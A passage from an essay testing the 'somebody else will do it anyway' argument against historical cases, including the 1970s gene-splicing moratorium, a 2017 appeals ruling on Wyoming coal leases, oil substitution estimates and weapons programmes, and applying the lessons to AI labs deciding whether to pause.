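As far as anybody knows, scientists around the world observed the moratorium, even though anyone who ignored it could have made a discovery first. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, most depended on a handful of public funders, and their members expected to publish their work, which would have exposed any cheating. The pause also covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. Scientists knew that their rivals were waiting too and would start again at the same time.

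Commercial competition soon strained the new rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the authorities had certified it as safe. The first biotechnology companies were just starting, and if Berg had written his letter five years later, he would have been asking firms with shareholders to stop as well.

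AI companies in 2026 are in that later position, with far more money at stake. Most of the feared dangers of recombinant DNA never appeared, and Watson came to regret signing the letter. Similarly, some people came to think that OpenAI had been too cautious about GPT-2. Neither case shows that the caution was unreasonable, because nobody knew beforehand whether the dangers were real.

### Coal that somebody else would have mined

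People have examined the "somebody else will" argument most closely for coal, because American law requires federal agencies to compare the environmental effects of going ahead with those of doing nothing. The US Bureau of Land Management wanted to lease land in Wyoming that held about two billion tons of coal. The leases would keep open two mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or about 6 percent of American emissions in 2008. The bureau nevertheless concluded that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference to emissions, because power stations would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere.

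Environmental groups sued, and the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The judges called the bureau's claim the "perfect substitution assumption". They found no evidence for it in the record, and held that it was irrational in any case because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. E&E News reported that this was the first major federal appeals court decision to address the theory directly.

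The bureau wrote that the replacement coal would be more expensive, yet assumed that power stations would buy just as much of it. But one of the official forecasts it relied on included a scenario where the price of coal was 52 percent higher in 2030 and Americans used 16 percent less, because power companies switched to gas, nuclear and renewable energy.

Withholding coal raises its price, so other mines sell more and customers buy less. As with jobs, others replace half of what is withheld if the two sides respond equally strongly. In general,

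substitution rate = s ÷ (s + d)

where s is how strongly other producers respond to a higher price and d is how strongly customers do. The rate reaches 1 only if customers ignore the price entirely or other producers can supply any amount without raising it.

The judges did not estimate how much of the coal other mines would have replaced, but the quantities were so large that refusing the leases would have had a real effect even at a high replacement rate. If other mines had replaced 90 percent of the coal and customers had used less electricity to make up for the rest, refusal would have avoided about 38 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. If power stations had burned gas in place of the remaining 10 percent, the reduction would have been roughly half that.

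Economists have estimated how much of the oil left in the ground by one producer would be replaced by others. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus, of the Stockholm Environment Institute, studied the proposed Keystone XL pipeline from Canada in 2014. They calculated that each extra barrel produced would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels, because it would lower the price. Other producers would therefore replace about 40 percent of a barrel that stayed in the ground. Brian Prest and colleagues, who allowed for uncertainty about how producers and consumers respond, later estimated the replaced share at roughly half. Such estimates depend on assumptions about the distant future. Erickson and Lazarus also noted that the pipeline would have almost no effect if producers would otherwise ship the same oil by other routes.

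The bureau also made a version of the strong form of the argument in its documents, describing the replacement coal as both worse for the environment and more expensive. These two points work against each other, because people buy less of a more expensive substitute. Skipping safety work, however, makes a careless AI lab's product cheaper, so the court's reasoning is less reassuring for AI than for coal.

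Stopping may also prevent less harm with AI than with coal when others replace only part of the work. If a mine closes and other producers replace half its coal, about half the damage is avoided, but rivals who replace half of an AI lab's work may still build the same dangerous system, only later. However, a leading lab that stops leaves its followers with less to copy, whereas closing a mine doesn't make it harder for others to dig.

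The judges ordered the bureau to redo its analysis but did not cancel the leases. Mining had already begun on three of the four tracts.

### Where the argument was right

The cases differ in how well the argument describes them:

| Case | Possible replacement | What it was doing | How far it replaced the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Other laboratories | One group had similar results and offered to wait | Not tested, because Joliot published |
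| Atomic bomb, 1942 to 1945 | Germany | It had given up on a wartime bomb | Not at all. The Soviet Union had a copy in 1949 |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Soviet Union | At work since 1946, spurred on by American work | Not tested. It was three years behind |
| Germ weapons, 1969 | Soviet Union | Expanding in secret | Fully |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Other laboratories | Waiting | Not at all, as far as anyone knows |
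| Oil | Other producers | Selling more as the price rises | By 40 to 50 percent, on published estimates |

The people who made the argument usually had little information about the rival. The Allies overestimated Germany, and Americans then underestimated the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb much earlier than they expected. So the history doesn't justify assuming that a feared rival is imaginary. The claim that others were trying to build the same thing was more accurate than the claim that they would finish it almost as soon.

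Famous cases are also a biased sample, because historians write more about weapons that somebody built. Sweden had a serious nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s and gave it up in the 1960s. No neighbour built a bomb in Sweden's place, and few people outside the country remember that Sweden might have built one.
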